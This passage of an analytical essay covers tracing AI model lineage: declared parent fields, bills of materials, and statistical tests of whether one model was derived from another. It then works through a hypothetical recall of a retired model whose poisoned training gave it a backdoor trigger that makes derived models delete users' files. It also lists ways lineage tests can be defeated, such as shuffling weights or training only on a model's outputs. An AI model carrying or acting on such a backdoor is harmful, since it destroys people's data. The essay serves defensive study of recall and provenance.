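*Lineage* is the record of which models, data and changes a model was made from. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, has an optional field for a model's parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such fields to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over several generations, of which 18 were made directly from the original. If IBM had warned only the makers of those 18, it would have missed the other 128 models.

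The trees show only what people chose to declare. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 29.6% of 1.92 million models named a parent and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the others really have no parent, so the share of derived models with a missing record is unknown. Even occasional gaps add up over several generations. If each maker names the parent 80% of the time, a chain of three steps is complete only about half the time:

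0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Longer chains of modification are common enough to matter. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models that people have modified in two or more rounds.

A model's written description sometimes identifies the parent model it was derived from. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that the first model named in the description was the correct parent in 54% of 2,055 test cases. But Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had no description, and that a child model's description tends to be shorter than its parent's.

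Records can also be wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that Pythia 2.8B, a widely used research model, was trained on a different version of its dataset than the one documented.

A *bill of materials* lists a product's components in a form that software can read. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes generating such lists for 97,940 models. All the lists had the required basic structure, but they often lacked information about limitations, safety risks and similar matters, because the software generating them could copy only what publishers had written. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, 2026) argues that using the lists in audits will remain theoretical until somebody can reliably recover the missing data.

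Creating the list during training would be better. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that does this and adds hashes and a signature. If V2's maker had recorded V1's hash in such a list, the provider could find V2 by searching for the hash, even if V2's name had since changed.

Few people currently trace a model's lineage. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) attributes this to incomplete documentation rather than a lack of interest.

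### Testing whether one model comes from another

When the records are missing, an investigator can compare the models themselves. The strongest tests need both sets of weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that rely on training starting from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and fine-tuning changes them only slightly, so a unit in the derived model still looks most like the unit in the same position in its parent. If the two models are unrelated, the best matches fall in random positions.

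A test by Zhu and colleagues identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models. One of the related models had received further training equal to more than a third of its ancestor's original training. Somebody can defeat this test by shuffling a model's units, which doesn't change its behaviour. A second test still works after shuffling, and it worked even when the researchers had retrained single layers from scratch, but it does not give exact probabilities.

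People also make models by *merging*, which roughly means averaging the weights of several models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a method that can estimate how much each model contributed from small samples of the weights. For a merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. The method needs a list of possible parents, though, and it still classed this merge as ambiguous. On a separate set of models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases and raised no false alarms in 107 difficult comparisons, though the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

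*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) confirms that some older methods of comparing model weights work less well after extensive fine-tuning. Its newer method gave similarity scores close to the maximum for every fine-tuned model tested.

If a company offers the suspect model only as a hosted service, an investigator has to rely on the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to the suspect, its possible parent and several unrelated models. The test classifies the suspect as derived from the parent if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with the unrelated models. On more than 600 fairly small models, the test found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real.

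*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) treats shared mistakes as evidence that two models are related. Its test uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong and an unrelated model answers differently. The test found 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly linking 1% of unrelated ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the method of Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4%. Much of the gap came from differences in how the models received the questions. When every model received them in the same plain format, the best older method found 81.6%.

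| Test | Access needed | Result | What defeats or weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs found | Shuffled units, for the exact version; training only on outputs |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both models' weights | 13 of 13 parents found; no false alarms in 107 comparisons | Added layers; missing candidate parents; training only on outputs |
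| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from all the models | 80–90% of relationships found | Heavy fine-tuning; deliberate disguise |
| *Stemma* | The parent's token scores and the suspect's answers | 87.8% found, with 1% false alarms | Models that cannot handle multiple choice; deliberate disguise |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The parent's training data in order, and answers from the suspect | Very strong evidence for all but six of more than 40 derived models | Missing training data; changes that badly damage the model |

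Models trained only on another model's outputs are the hardest to trace. They share no weights with the original, so Zhu and colleagues count them as independent. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a hidden pattern that a developer plants in a model before release. A model trained on that model's answers can inherit the pattern if its training text overlaps with the pattern's subject. Five other planted patterns did not survive this kind of training. V1's provider would have had to plant such a pattern before March 2027.

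No test is accurate enough to be run on every model on a hosting site. Hugging Face had 2.9 million models in July 2026. If 200 of them came from V1, a test with *Stemma*'s error rates would find about 176 but also flag about 29,000 unrelated models. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged models would be real descendants. The provider should narrow the search by declared parents, release dates and model structure before testing.

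Bin Adil and Aamir deliberately accept missed relationships to avoid false accusations, which is sensible in a public dispute about copying. In a recall, the provider should accept more false alarms, because a private warning to the wrong company leads to a few hours of unnecessary testing, while a missed descendant could destroy somebody's files.

### Recalling V1 in 2031

Suppose a security researcher examining V2 finds the trigger in 2031, three years after V1's retirement and seven years before the family in Claim C would lose its files. The researcher reports it to V2's maker, because V2 is the only name on the product. The maker knows from its licence that V2 came from V1 and tells the provider.

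The provider loads its stored copy of V1 on an isolated computer, enters the trigger and sees the same behaviour. This confirms that the backdoor did not come from the fine-tuning. If the provider had deleted V1, it could use the copy it licensed to V2's maker. The provider should also test its other versions, since any trained on the same poisoned pages could have the same backdoor.

Giving a suspect model the trigger is now a better test than any comparison of ancestry. If the model then tries to delete files, it is dangerous whoever made it. A model that doesn't react may still respond to a slightly different trigger, so its maker needs a warning if the model is a known descendant.

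| Who may have the fault | How the provider can find them | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| V2's maker and any other licensee | Contracts | Good |
| Customers who fine-tuned V1 on the provider's service | Account records | Good, though these models probably closed with V1 |
| Firms that built on V2 | V2's maker, lineage fields and weight tests | Good for licensed models, patchy for published ones |
| Services that use V1 or V2 without saying so | The trigger, or tests based on answers | Only if somebody thinks to test them |
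| Developers who trained models on V1's outputs | Old customer logs and the trigger | Poor, because the logs may be gone |
| Holders of leaked or offline copies | Public warnings | Mostly unreachable |

V1's provider does not know the family, so V2's maker has to warn it or send an update that replaces the model. Former customers of the hosted V1 need a different message, because V1 can no longer harm them. But a company that let it handle files in 2028 may want to check whether the trigger appeared at the time.

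The provider must also decide when to publish the trigger, because attackers could use it. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. V1's provider could tell its licensees first and then publish a warning with V1's hash and the names of known derived models. Later it should publish the trigger or a safe way to test for it, since people with unrecorded copies have no other way to check them.

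Some copies would remain in use even after a well-run recall. The family might run V2 on a computer that never receives updates, or V2's maker might have closed in 2030 without passing on its customer list. In either case, Claim C could still arise in 2038.

In a recall for the dosing error in Claim A, the hospital would have to find patients instead of models, so a derivation test would not help. The hospital would depend on the search of patient files in Frimpong's checklist, which works only if the files mention V1.

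### What medical-device identifiers would add

Medicine already has a system for finding products after they leave the market. Since 2013, US rules have required most medical devices to carry a *unique device identifier*. One part identifies the model and its maker, and the other can give the lot, serial number or manufacturing date. A public database lists the models. The EU has a similar system, in which hospitals record the identifiers of the highest-risk implants and give patients a card describing the implant.

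Such records matter most when a product stays in use after its maker stops selling it. Medtronic withdrew its Sprint Fidelis heart leads in 2007 because some were breaking, but doctors had already implanted about 268,000. Replacing a lead was itself risky, so doctors needed to know which patients had one so they could monitor them.

The EU system also covers medical software. A new algorithm that changes the software's performance or safety requires a new model identifier, while a minor fix changes only the second part. If the supplier of the hospital's prescribing software replaced V1, the software would probably need a new identifier. But the identifier would identify only the supplier's software, so the supplier would still have to record that the software had contained V1.

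AI models could use the same two-part design. The first part could be a hash that identifies the weights, and the second could give the service, date and settings. A public register would keep the first part available if the provider closed, and the hospital would save both parts with each prescription.

Models are harder to recall than medical devices, partly because someone can copy a model, turn it into a new product and remove the label, which nobody can do with a heart lead. A register of models would therefore need to record which models each one was derived from, and the gaps on Hugging Face suggest that making this field optional would not be enough. Requiring it only for commercial models would cover V2 without burdening every hobbyist.

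### Whether the provider has to warn

Retirement does not generally end a manufacturer's duty to warn. Carmakers, for example, recall models they stopped selling years ago. In Germany, manufacturers must monitor their products because of the danger those products still pose, so V1's provider would probably have to warn V2's maker in 2031, though it might not have to pay for the repair. In 2008, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim that a manufacturer should pay to refit dangerously defective nursing beds, because a warning would normally be enough to protect people.

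American law varies by state. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller's duty to warn after a sale depends on what the seller knew about the risk and whether the risk justifies the effort of a warning. It also depends on whether the seller can identify the people in danger, whether they are probably unaware of it, and whether they could act on a warning. V2's maker meets all of these conditions. A stranger who trained a model on V1's outputs probably does not, because the provider cannot identify that person.

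Requiring providers to warn only people they can identify creates a bad incentive, because a provider with poor records may have fewer people to warn. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking whom the provider could have identified with reasonable records. A public notice also costs little, so a lack of addresses should rarely excuse a provider's failure to warn.

EU safety laws add more specific duties, but these don't apply well to V1. Article 20 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to correct or recall a system that breaks the rules and to inform deployers. This article and the Act's record-keeping rules could cover the prescribing software but not V1 itself, and software from 2028 may be exempt.

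The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fits V2 better if V2 is software that the family installs. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, before V2's release but after V1's. A manufacturer normally has to fix security flaws for at least five years, which for V2 means until June 2033. The manufacturer must also report a flaw in a component to the component's maker and keep a machine-readable list of its main components. V2's maker would have to deal with the backdoor in 2031 and, if V1 counts as a component, tell V1's provider. If nobody found the backdoor until 2038, the five-year minimum would have passed.

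The two firms can use the licence for V1 to fill some of these gaps. The licence should require each firm to tell the other about serious faults, keep a list of the firms it supplies, and put the same terms in its contracts with them. These duties should last as long as anybody uses a derived model, and bind whoever buys either firm's assets. Otherwise, if a provider closes in 2032, there could be nobody responsible for passing on a warning that arrives a year later.
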